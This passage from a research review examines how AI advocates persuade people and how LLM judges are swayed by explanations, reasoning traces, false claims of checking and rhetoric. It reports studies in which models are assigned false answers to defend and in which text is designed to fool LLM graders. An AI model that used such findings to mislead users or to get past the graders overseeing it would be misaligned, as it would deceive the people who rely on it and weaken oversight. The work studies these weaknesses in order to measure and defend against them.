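In the third experiment, 420 students were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not, which makes the comparison more secure. It was also a much harder test for the advisor, because the fifth question was always one that the participant had answered correctly with great confidence (95 on average). Every switch was therefore a mistake. With feedback, 67% switched after a perfect record and 21% after four wrong answers. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

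The 67% was arguably reasonable, even though it looks like an alarming failure. Someone who initially considers every rate of accuracy equally likely should give an advisor with four right answers out of four a 5/6 chance of being right next time. The feedback had also shown participants that two of their own four confident answers were wrong. Across all four experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with a confidence of 90 or more were incorrect. It makes sense for someone whose confident answers are wrong about half the time to side with an advisor who has a perfect record so far.

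Trusting the advisor was still the wrong choice every time, because the advisor had changed its behaviour. People whose feedback had confirmed the advisor's perfect record were more likely to give up a correct answer than people who had received no feedback. A good record is evidence about the next answer only if whatever produced the record also produces that answer, and an advocate with a reason to deceive could build a good record deliberately.

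The same reasoning makes the 61% in the first experiment hard to excuse. If an advisor's first four answers were all wrong, the chance that its fifth is right should be about 1/6. With only two options, its support for one answer is good evidence for the other, which the participant already had.

### Hints, human advisors and first impressions

Some participants in the third experiment received a single line stating the supposedly correct answer, with no reasons. Conversations were much more persuasive than these hints, at 42% compared with 17% on the fifth question. But feedback had a similar effect on both, and the figure for hints was 25% after a perfect record and 6% after a record of errors. People may have learned how well the advisor's answer predicted the truth, as they would with any other signal, without building trust through conversation. A secondary measure, the change in confidence,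 gave slight evidence that conversation strengthened the effect of the record.

Human advisors gained little from a good record. The fourth experiment recruited 263 decision-makers online and gave them all feedback. A perfect record instead of a mixed one raised final acceptance of GPT-5's answer from 55% to 90%, but of a human advisor's answer only from 45% to 51%. The researchers suggest that human advisors often couldn't explain even a correct answer convincingly, so their explanations lost some of the trust their record had earned. Even when assigned a true answer, human advisors made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

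Participants also mostly trusted the models from the start and needed evidence of errors to trust them less. When GPT-5 disagreed with a participant in their first conversation, it persuaded them 83% of the time, and this rate did not rise significantly when the model had a perfect record. In an exploratory comparison that adjusted for how often the advice was true, however, the rate did rise, from 74% to 90%.

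Participants sometimes noticed those errors without acting on them. In the second experiment, they rated the always-wrong advisor as making more errors than the always-right one, but followed both about equally often. They were also bad at working out why an advisor was wrong. In the first experiment, participants whose advisor had always been wrong gave almost the same rating to the explanation that it had made honest errors as to the explanation that someone had told it to mislead them. The difference matters because an honest but ignorant advisor will probably keep making the same kinds of mistake, whereas a deceptive one can choose when to lie.

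The quiz takers in the study by Liu and colleagues did grow warier of Claude's wrong answers, but they could earn money for accuracy and had twice as many conversations as the participants in the track-record experiments. Those participants had no financial reason to be right, and four short conversations may be too few for people to learn much without help.

### The truth helps only against confident people

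People who don't know an advocate's record still have some protection if false arguments fail more often than true ones. Participants in the first experiment had no such protection, since they switched to the advisor's answer 76% of the time when it was true and 82% when it was false. With the researchers' 40% as the baseline for both, S is 39 points, D is −3, and the uninformative share is 0.93. S is large partly because the questions chosen were ones on which people were unsure and the advisor disagreed.

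Arguing for the truth helps an advisor more when people are surer of their own answers. The researchers pooled 677 conversations with language models in which the advisor disagreed with the participant and its record could not be confused with the truth of its current answer. In their statistical model, the advantage of arguing for the truth was about 1 point when the participant's confidence was 50, and about 17 points when it was 90. Nearly all of this increase came from people who were already right. As their confidence rose from 50 to 90, the advisor's estimated success in talking them out of the correct answer fell from 82% to 60%. People who were confidently wrong were almost as easy to correct as people who were unsure.

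This protection covers only a small part of what people might ask about. Participants gave 21% of their initial answers with a confidence of 90 or more, and nearly half of those were wrong. The protection also seems to require a conversation. When advice came as a one-line hint, people were no more likely to accept true hints than false ones, however confident they had been.

In the fourth experiment, participants were confident and the advisor's final answer was true half the time, so the effect can be split in the same way. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time when its answer was true and 63% when it was false, while the human advisors succeeded 65% and 33% of the time. With a baseline of 5% for switching by chance, U is about 0.90 for GPT-5 and 0.73 for the humans. The difference in truth advantage between the two kinds of advisor was not statistically significant, but it fits the worrying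 possibility that better persuaders depend less on being right.

Human advisors may have succeeded more often with true answers as much because they argued poorly when lying as because true answers are easier to defend. When they had to argue against the answer they had originally chosen, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their original answer, the figures were much closer, at 56% and 43%. They did worst when arguing for false answers they probably knew were false.

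### Advocates who give themselves away

A language model's concession is also a sign that its assigned answer is false. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 abandoned their assigned answer in 4% of all conversations, and that answer was false in all but one of them. When a model disagreed with the participant, it succeeded 71% of the time if it held its position and 8% of the time if it conceded.

Half of the concessions came from a single puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The starter reaches half its ten-day size on day nine, but models assigned the false answer had to defend day five, and they conceded in 54% of those conversations. Some falsehoods are hard to defend coherently, which is a legitimate reason for the true answer to win. Other concessions had less to do with the participant. About a fifth came in the model's first message, and in 14 of the 119 the model corrected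 someone who already agreed with the false answer.

Only 12 of the 677 pooled conversations contained a concession, but removing them reduced the models' overall truth advantage enough that it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The link between the truth advantage and confidence became slightly stronger. As *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* points out, removing these conversations isn't neutral, because a model may concede precisely when the other person understands the question well. The true advantage for a model that never concedes could therefore be larger than the estimate from the remaining conversations.

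GPT-5 conceded in none of its 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the puzzles that caused most of the trouble, but on the remaining puzzles, GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations where it defended false answers. People therefore may not be able to rely on newer AI advocates to admit when they are defending a false answer.

### What trust can rest on without feedback

People who never learn whether the advice was right can't estimate π themselves, but a developer or an independent tester could do it for them by checking a sample of the model's answers and publishing the result for each kind of question. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* cites several earlier experiments in which people relied more on systems described to them as more accurate.

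A small sample can be enough. If a tester checks 20 answers at random and finds 18 correct, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 68% to 99%. Even the bottom of that range is above the break-even point for Claude in the quiz and about equal to DeepSeek's. The estimate applies only to questions like those in the sample, and only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is checking. A tester should therefore choose which answers to check after the model has given them. The tester should also keep checking, because participants in the third experiment who trusted a perfect record had no warning that it was about to end.

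Evidence that judges can check for themselves, such as the certified quotations in the human consultancies, is a better basis for trust because they don't need to know how often the advocate is right. Even if those judges would have scored 60% alone instead of 50%, the advocate would have raised their acceptance of true answers by 28 points without changing their acceptance of false ones, at 40%. Listening to such an advocate helps even if it usually lies, as long as the judge keeps responding to its arguments in the same way.

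## Control messages that show what moves an LLM judge

The agreement shift and the truth-tracking gain don't show which part of a message changed a judge's mind. The judge may have responded to the reasons, the style, the length or the presence of an explanation. A control message keeps some of these features and removes others. The experimenter holds the question, answer and evidence fixed, varies the message and compares the verdicts.

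This method suits LLM judges, which can judge the same answer many times with different text and no memory of the earlier versions.

### A ladder of controls

Cai and colleagues built a fairly complete set of controls into JUPE, the benchmark they used in their experiment with image questions. In one example, a chart shows GDP per capita for several countries, the question is which country ended second lowest, and the proposed answer is Ethiopia. The judge always sees the chart, the question and the answer, but the accompanying text varies.

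| Accompanying text | In the Ethiopia example | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Baseline |
| Empty text | General remarks about examining the image carefully | Compared with no text: the presence of something shaped like an explanation |
| Explanation from another item | A description of disease burden in Tajikistan | Compared with empty text: specific content that doesn't fit the question |
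| Plain justification | Pakistan's line ends lowest and Ethiopia's ends just above it | Compared with empty text: reasons for this answer |
| Reasoning trace | Similar reasons, written together with the answer | Compared with a plain justification: reasoning that accompanied the answer instead of following it |
| Deliberate persuasion | The same reasons, presented as what everyone would agree on | Compared with the reasoning trace: rhetoric |

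The test of rhetoric uses the reasoning trace as its baseline because the persuasive texts are rewrites of it. The model that wrote them had to keep the original evidence and stay between 80 and 100 words, the same range required for the traces and plain justifications. A difference between a trace and its persuasive version therefore can't come from extra length or new evidence.

Removing the reasons from an explanation tends to change other features of the text too. The empty text was a single fixed passage, written at a much higher reading level than the real explanations. Four human annotators rated it 3.2 out of 5 for readability, compared with about 4.8 for the plausible texts. It also drew its conclusion "with moderate confidence", which may have made it less persuasive to some judges. Several empty passages, matched to the real explanations for reading level and tone, would make this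 control more convincing.

An explanation from another item is easier to read, but it isn't neutral, because it suggests that whoever produced the answer was looking at the wrong picture. Comparing plain justification with empty text therefore gives the better estimate of what relevant reasons add.

### Reasons raise acceptance, but rhetoric adds nothing

The 14 judges evaluated 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones about medical images, charts and pictures that often lead models to describe things that aren't there.

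| Accompanying text | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Change in c | Change in d' | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% | – | – | – |
| Empty text | 74.9% | 54.5% | +0.08 | +0.02 | – |
| From another item | 46.0% | 25.5% | +0.95 | +0.05 | 0.97 |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | −0.39 | +0.04 | 0.95 |
| Reasoning trace | 88.3% | 71.4% | −0.45 | +0.09 | 0.91 |
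| Deliberate persuasion | 87.4% | 70.1% | −0.39 | +0.06 | 0.93 |

The uninformative share, U, is above 0.9 for plain justifications, reasoning traces and deliberate persuasion when calculated from the average changes in c and d'. The true share could be somewhat lower. The 95% intervals for the change in d' all include zero, but their upper ends lie between +0.20 and +0.31, and a gain of that size would reduce U to between 0.74 and 0.80.

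The empty text made judges slightly less willing to accept an answer, so the presence of an explanation can't account for the rise in acceptance. With the empty text as the baseline, the shift from a plain justification grows from −0.39 to −0.47. (Both changes from the empty text itself are too small for U to mean much.)

The explanation from another item had the largest effect. Acceptance fell by 32 points for wrong answers and 31 for right ones, so the agreement shift was −31 points and the truth-tracking gain was less than 1 point. A tester who looked only at wrong answers would see the rejection rate rise from 42% to 75% and might conclude that the judges had become much better at spotting errors.

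The empty text also shows how many verdicts change just because the prompt has changed. Judges chose from four verdicts, ranging from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". They accepted 10% of the wrong answers they had called definitely incorrect with no text when the empty text was added, and 36% to 39% when a plausible explanation was added instead. The explanation's content therefore accounts for about 26 to 29 points.

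Rhetoric had zero correlation with effect across the 41 persuasion techniques. Texts built on threats had the highest rhetoric ratings and reduced rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, while deliberately information-dense texts had the lowest ratings and reduced it by nearly as much, 14.4 points. However, this finding covers only fairly mild rhetoric, because the techniques' average ratings ran from about 1.8 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for plain justifications. The judges also agreed poorly on which techniques worked best, so a ranking from one judge may not hold for another. These techniques are not the worst cases either, since earlier work shows that text designed to fool an LLM grader can raise scores whatever the quality of the answer.

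### How much information the text contains

Cai and colleagues also gave 11 of the judges a blank image. Without an explanation, these judges accepted 45.7% of the right answers and 40.1% of the wrong ones. Adding a plain justification raised these figures to 70.4% and 62.9%. Acceptance rose by about 24 points on average, but the gap between right and wrong answers widened by only 2. The justifications evidently contained very little that helped these judges tell which answers were right.

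When the same judges were given the real image, their agreement shifted by 15 points, so seeing the evidence reduced the effect but did not remove it.

Graders often receive the explanation and the answer as one response instead of as separately labelled parts. In this form, six open models raised their average ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 when the parts were separate. Ratings of right answers also rose more. Experiments that separate the answer from the explanation may therefore understate the effect in ordinary grading.

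Pointing at the evidence can do more harm than only describing it. In a separate set of 120 questions about everyday scenes, the experimenters drew a red box around the object named in the answer. A plain justification reduced the share of wrong answers that judges rejected from 73.0% to 57.5%, and adding the box reduced it to 50.3%. Acceptance of right answers rose by only 0.4 points. The box therefore seems to have misled judges rather than just added no information, though judges already accepted 96% of right answers, which left little room for an increase.

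### Judges that know the answer and judges that resist

A judge might rely on an explanation only because it can't answer the question itself. To test this, Cai and colleagues took 70 easy questions and paired each with a deliberately wrong answer. When asked directly, the judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when shown the answer alone and 77% when it came with a persuasive explanation. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by 6 percentage points when it read the explanations. These results show that knowing the answer reduces the problem without eliminating it. Because the set contains no right answers, it can't show whether the effect was uninformative or misleading.

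For two of the 14 judges, the criterion didn't move towards acceptance in the main experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter, by 0.11 to 0.12, whether the text was empty, plain, a reasoning trace or persuasive, so the content of the text seems to have had little effect.

GPT-5.6 Luna is the judge that became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Plain justifications raised its truth-tracking by 8 points, but empty text raised it by about 5, so the reasons account for only about 3. Without the empty-text comparison, the whole improvement would have looked like careful use of the explanations. On the everyday scenes, plain justifications also made Luna more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, so its resistance to persuasion may depend on the type of question.

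All the judges ran at the lowest reasoning level their settings allowed. When six open models reasoned before giving a verdict, explanations raised their ratings of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points instead of about 14. Stronger models that reason for longer might be swayed even less, but this experiment doesn't test them.

### Asking the judge to be careful

The experimenters then tried five one-sentence instructions on ten judges. For these judges, persuasive explanations had reduced rejection of wrong answers from 40.2% to 24.4%. Telling the judges to be conservative about accepting answers raised this to 30.4%, and telling them to work out an answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warning them that the explanation might be biasing or persuasive, or asking them to summarise it, changed the rate by less than a percentage point on average.

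The effects of these instructions can be split into S and D like those of any other message. The conservative instruction increased rejection of wrong answers by 6 points and of right answers by 3, so S is −4.5 points and D is +1.5, which means that it mostly made the judges stricter. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement on wrong answers came from two small Gemma models, whose rejection of right answers also rose by about 15 points. InternVL3.5-8B, one of the judges most affected by explanations, didn't improve at all.

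The experiment doesn't include a control with the same instructions but no explanation, so the conservative instruction may have made some judges stricter about everything rather than weakening the explanations' influence.

### When an account of checking makes judges suspicious

In Chen and colleagues' restaurant audits, longer text had the opposite effect. Five models judged 19 tasks, giving 4,551 usable verdicts. Each recommendation came with no added text, a four-step summary, a walkthrough claiming to have checked each requirement, or the same walkthrough with an extra claim to have re-examined one requirement. When the recommendation was flawed, that requirement was the one it broke, so the claim was false. The judge could always see a customer review that revealed the error.

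The false claim didn't help flawed recommendations get through. Judges rejected between 99.3% and 100% of them at every level, and in 98% of these cases they named the requirement the restaurant actually broke. But judges wrongly rejected more sound recommendations with the longest account than with none. The rate rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next-80B, from 53% to 75% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 37% to 58% for Gemma 3 27B. It also rose for two Claude Opus models, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, but neither trend is statistically distinguishable from chance.

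The average criterion c, with its sign reversed from Chen and colleagues' convention, rises from +0.94 with no account to +1.58 with the longest account, a shift of 0.64 towards rejection. Discriminability rises from 2.42 to 2.68, and U is 0.83.

The increase in suspicion is clear, but this U is much less certain than the values from JUPE. After the two longer accounts, judges rejected every flawed recommendation, so d' depends heavily on the loglinear correction for rates of 100%. Ten times as many judgments with the same perfect record would have given a d' of about 3.3. In percentage points, S is about −11 and D about −10, because the judges initially accepted only about 1% of flawed recommendations and that rate could hardly fall.

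The judges' stated reasons offer a partial explanation. When the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, the judges cited this problem in about 60% of wrongful rejections. Adding the names removed that complaint, but Qwen3-Next-80B's wrongful rejection rate still rose from 25% to 65% as the account got longer. In about half of the remaining wrongful rejections across all judges, the stated reason was that no review positively confirmed one of the requirements. Qwen3-Next-80B was also almost as confident when wrongly rejecting a sound recommendation as when correctly accepting one (94.4 and 94.9 out of 100 on average), so filtering out its less confident verdicts would not help.

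The accounts that claimed more checking were also longer, so it is hard to separate the effect of the claims from the effect of length. Chen and colleagues think the claims matter more, partly because the longest account caused no more wrongful rejections than the second longest. A long account with no claims of checking would have tested this directly.

### Why the two experiments point in opposite directions

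Differences between the judges can't fully explain the contrast, because Gemma 3 27B was a judge in both experiments. Its criterion moved 0.39 towards acceptance when it read plain justifications of answers about images, and 0.68 towards rejection when it read the longest accounts of checking restaurants.

A justification in JUPE describes something in the image that would make the answer right, whereas an account of checking mostly asserts that a requirement has passed inspection, without citing a particular review. The empty text in JUPE also claims a careful examination, and it too moved judges towards rejection, though only slightly. So both experiments may show that claims of diligence persuade judges less than reasons do.

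The judges were also far better at reading the evidence in the restaurant task. With no accompanying text, they rejected about 99% of flawed recommendations, compared with 42% of wrong answers in JUPE. A judge may rely on an explanation's description of an X-ray that it can't interpret. It has less need for a description when it can read all the reviews itself, and each additional claim gives it something else to check against them and find unsupported.

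Instructions may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues told each judge that it was an independent quality-control reviewer, that the assistant was sometimes wrong, and that it should verify claims against the evidence. JUPE asked its judges only whether the answer was correct. But the conservative instruction had a modest average effect, so instructions are unlikely to be the full explanation.

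Swapping the texts could separate these explanations. Restaurant auditors would see reasons drawn from the reviews, and image judges would see claims of careful checking. Running both versions under both sets of instructions would show how much the instructions matter.

### Reasoning traces and the share of right answers

Graders increasingly have access to reasoning traces. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had models judge answers from other models that reason before answering, with and without the reasoning. They concluded that reasoning sways weak judges towards acceptance, while strong judges can sometimes use it to find errors.

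The paper reports wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers as shares of all answers, so these figures need converting before they can be split. For example, Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% of one set of factual questions correctly. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged all of Qwen3-8B's answers without seeing any reasoning, it wrongly accepted 22.0% of them. Dividing 22.0% by 76.8%, the share of answers that were wrong, gives an acceptance rate of 28.6% for wrong answers.

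| Judge | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Accuracy | S | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% → 95.7% | 49.7% → 85.7% | 58.2% → 33.2% | +23.6 | −12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 88.8% → 82.8% | 30.5% → 28.6% | 74.0% → 74.0% | −3.9 | −2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91.4% → 75.0% | 45.1% → 23.4% | 63.4% → 76.2% | −19.0 | +2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.5% → 56.0% | 28.6% → 7.6% | 75.8% → 84.0% | −27.8 | −6.7 |

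The reasoning made Qwen3-8B, a weak judge, much more willing to accept answers, especially wrong ones. The accuracy of DeepSeek and Claude rose, but mainly because they became stricter and more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, Claude's accuracy would have fallen by nearly 7 points. DeepSeek's would have risen by 2.6 points, but its d' fell from 1.49 to 1.40, so the evidence that it gained information is weak.

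When most answers are right, the same problem makes the weak judge look better than it is. On school mathematics questions, where 94% of the answers were correct, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6% because the judge accepted 99% of all answers. It accepted 87% of the wrong answers, up from 40%, although there were only 30 of these.

Tu and colleagues also assembled 70 right and 70 wrong answers to harder mathematics problems. None of the three strong judges became more accurate with reasoning on this set. GPT-4o fell from 95.7% to 90.0%, DeepSeek from 58.6% to 56.4% and Claude from 63.6% to 62.1%. Only Llama 3.1 8B, a weak judge, improved, rising from 52.9% to 63.6%. On this evidence, strong judges may occasionally gain a little information from reasoning, but not consistently.

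The strong judges may have been cautious partly because of how the experimenters asked the question. Judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. Reasoning traces often express doubt. For example, one model trying to work out when Toyota entered the United States wrote "Maybe the answer is 1958". A judge that notices this doubt has a good reason to reply "uncertain", even if it thinks the answer is probably right.

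This caution disappeared when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning. On factual questions, Claude's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 12% to 63%, and GPT-4o's rose from 17% to 87%. Claude accepted fewer right answers than before, and GPT-4o only slightly more, so D was about −33 points for both. Reasoning that misleads this badly is a more serious problem than a general rise in agreement. But DeepSeek and Qwen wrote different answers as well as different reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that better writing caused the difference in results.

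In a further test, the experimenters inserted four true but irrelevant facts, such as the freezing point of water, into the reasoning. At the start of the text, these facts cut Qwen3-8B's overall acceptance from 91% to 61% and GPT-4o's from 49% to 18%. At the end, they cut acceptance only to 86% and 39%. Replacing the true facts with false ones had a less consistent effect. About 45% of these answers were right, so the changes in overall acceptance roughly measure S, but D can't be calculated from them. An explanation from another item had a similar effect in JUPE, since obviously misplaced text makes most judges reject more.

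### What empty explanations do to people

Psychologists have found similar effects in people. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012), in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, showed people the names of celebrities, some with a photograph of the celebrity at work. One group judged the claim that each celebrity was alive, and another the claim that each was dead. For unfamiliar names, the photographs made people more likely to believe either claim. The design guarantees that this kind of effect is uninformative, because a photograph that supports opposite claims equally well can't help anyone tell which is true. Brief verbal descriptions had much the same effect.

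According to Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), the best-supported explanation is that a related photograph makes the claim easier to process. The original researchers had speculated that photographs and words help people come up with "pseudo evidence" for a claim, the British Psychological Society reported. Either process might have a counterpart in an LLM judge, but the JUPE results don't show which.

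*Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* found that the photograph effect depends on the setting in which people judge claims, so an experimenter should keep that setting the same across controls. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* notes that other researchers have replicated the effect several times, but that a large replication found little or no persuasive effect from brain images in neuroscience articles.

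"Placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information, are closer to the empty text in JUPE. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several experiments with them. In one, people trusted a system that recommended healthy choices more when it gave an explanation, whether real or placebic. In another, placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. In a third, they increased trust only when people thought a human had written them. But people who received useful explanations of chess puzzles did better on later tests than people who received placebic ones.

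Some people do notice when explanations are nonsense. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised people's reported trust in a classifier, and they lowered it when the classifier was highly accurate. When the classifier was moderately accurate, the rate of mistrust was highest with random explanations. Most of these studies measured trust or agreement without separating right answers from wrong ones, so they provide little evidence about D.

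Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran a closer human parallel to JUPE in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. There were five groups of 25 people. Each person judged four right and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

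| Text shown with the answer | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | S | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | – | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.0 | 7.3 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. The reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so its truth-tracking gain was the same as that of arguments for and against. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so every S and D in the table has a margin of error of about 10 points or more. The study is too small to show that people gain more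 from reasoning traces than LLM judges do, or that any of these texts is better than the others.

People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. When participants said that a reasoning trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and were right in 56% of their judgments. When they said that it hadn't helped, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and were right in 67% of their judgments.

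## Measuring without an answer key

Palod and colleagues could mark their participants' judgments because exam problems have agreed answers. Many evaluations have no answer key. Senior judges disagree about how to decide some cases, voters disagree about policies, and nobody can look up which of two draft letters is better. On such questions, an experimenter can't count how often a participant accepts true and false answers.

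Without an answer key, an experimenter can still calculate the agreement shift S on two-option questions by having the advocate argue both sides of every question. The experimenter cannot calculate the truth-tracking gain D or the uninformative share, which depends on D. On a pure question of values, D has no meaning.

Researchers have several substitutes for D, and each rests on an assumption that can fail.

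### Sensitivity to who is arguing

If a judge's verdict depends on which advocate takes which side, the verdict reflects more than the facts of the case. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used this idea to test language models as legal decision tools. They chose 15 appeals in which the human judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of each case. The 20 judges were also language models, many of them tested with both more and less reasoning. They read the facts and one argument from each side, always by different advocates, and named the winner.

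For any two advocates, pairwise persuadability is

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won and n is the number of trials between them. An advocate who wins 75% of the time gives a p₂ of 0.25, and the maximum is 0.5. The merits of the cases cancel out on average because chance decides which advocate gets which side. Population persuadability is the average of p₂ over all pairs of advocates, weighted by the number of trials.

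Population persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, meaning the more successful advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of the time. In each judge's most unequal pairing, the stronger advocate won 63% to 91% of the time. The formula ignores which advocate won, so chance alone pushes the score above zero. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge who paid no attention to the advocates would still score about 0.04. The score also depends on the choice of advocates. Four equally skilled advocates would produce a score near zero even if each could persuade the judge of anything when arguing alone.

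A low score can also come from a judge that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. To check for this, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties in the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. They also had each judge decide cases without hearing arguments, then read a single argument for the side it had ruled against.

| Judge | Population persuadability | Verdict changes when order is reversed | Verdict changes after one opposing argument |
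|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.19 | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.12 | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5-nano's verdicts depended heavily on the order of the arguments, and most one-sided arguments swayed it, even though the first column makes it look like the most independent judge. GPT-5.1 has a similar score for a better reason, since its verdicts mostly followed its own assessment of the case.

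The one-sided trials also include a fairly clear case of persuasion without information. With the larger of its two reasoning budgets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 11% of the time when it read the opposing argument afresh, and 55% of the time when the argument came as a user's reply to Claude's earlier verdict. The facts and arguments were the same in both cases, so their legal content can't explain the extra changes of verdict.

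### When the better advocate deserves to win

Sensitivity to the advocate isn't always a fault. Suppose a skilled advocate and a weak one argue opposite sides of 200 cases that have right answers the experimenter doesn't know. Each argues the right side in 100 of them. One judge likes polished writing, and another responds only to precedents. The skilled advocate finds the decisive precedent whenever it has the right side. The weak advocate never finds it, so the second judge guesses in the other 100 cases.

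| Judge responds to | Skilled advocate wins on right side | Skilled advocate wins on wrong side | p₂ | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 75 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Precedents | 100 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.25 | 75% |

The two judges have the same persuadability, but the skilled advocate teaches the first one nothing and helps the second a great deal.

Suttle and Lillis tried to separate legal content from rhetorical form by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments that the real lawyers had made. If judges respond to content, this should help a weak advocate catch up. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. In a more direct test, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argued with the summary against a copy of themselves without it. The version with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons (two advocates before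 four judges), with win rates between 51% and 68%. GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, gained more. Content therefore seems to matter somewhat, though only one of the eight results was significant on its own, and all eight came from the same 15 cases.

They also reasoned that if content matters, models should be more persuadable where they have enough legal knowledge to recognise a good argument. Models were indeed less persuadable on Irish cases than on American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. But there were only five cases per country, so the difference could easily be due to the particular cases used.

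Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side, and chose the argument more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Like the AI judges, both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest, which the AI judges consistently did. The AI judges may be responding to something lawyers don't value, but two graduates who agreed only slightly more often than chance are too weak a standard to settle the question. Practising judges would be a better standard, but nobody has yet compared them with these models.

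### Checking the advocate's claims

Fact-checkers can often verify an advocate's individual claims even when nobody can say which side is right. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers used AI models, checked against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims.

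Each model followed one of eight randomly chosen strategies. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinion by 10.6 points compared with a control group. A bare instruction to be persuasive moved it by 8.3 points, and appeals to the listener's moral values moved it less. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

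Raters judged 81% of the claims accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Otherwise it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. Listeners therefore heard more accurate claims when the model was told to use information (roughly 16, compared with at most 8), but also more inaccurate ones (roughly 10, compared with at most 2).

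The falsehoods seem to be more a by-product of making so many claims than the cause of the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Listeners' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims they heard (a correlation of 0.05). Limiting the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it lost its lead over champion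 debaters who had practised against it. The AI used fewer words of total certainty than people did, so the confident wording that Liu and colleagues linked to Claude's success can't explain its lead in these conversations.

Many accurate claims for one side do not necessarily show that it is right. If a model can find 25 sound points for raising a tax and 25 for cutting it, then hearing the 25 for raising it is no reason to favour raising it, though the listener may still learn a lot about taxes.

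The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues show that arguments can differ widely in accuracy and still move belief by nearly the same amount. Nearly all of the theories were false, so there is something close to an answer key. With GPT-4o under its normal safeguards, claims against the theories averaged 87 out of 100 for accuracy and claims for them averaged 67.5, so anyone who checked the claims would have had a good clue to the truth. But belief moved 12.9 points when the model argued against a theory and 11.9 when it argued for one, which gives an S of 12.4 points and a D of only 0.5. Accuracy scores therefore measure what a careful checker could have learned, which may be far more than the listener learned.

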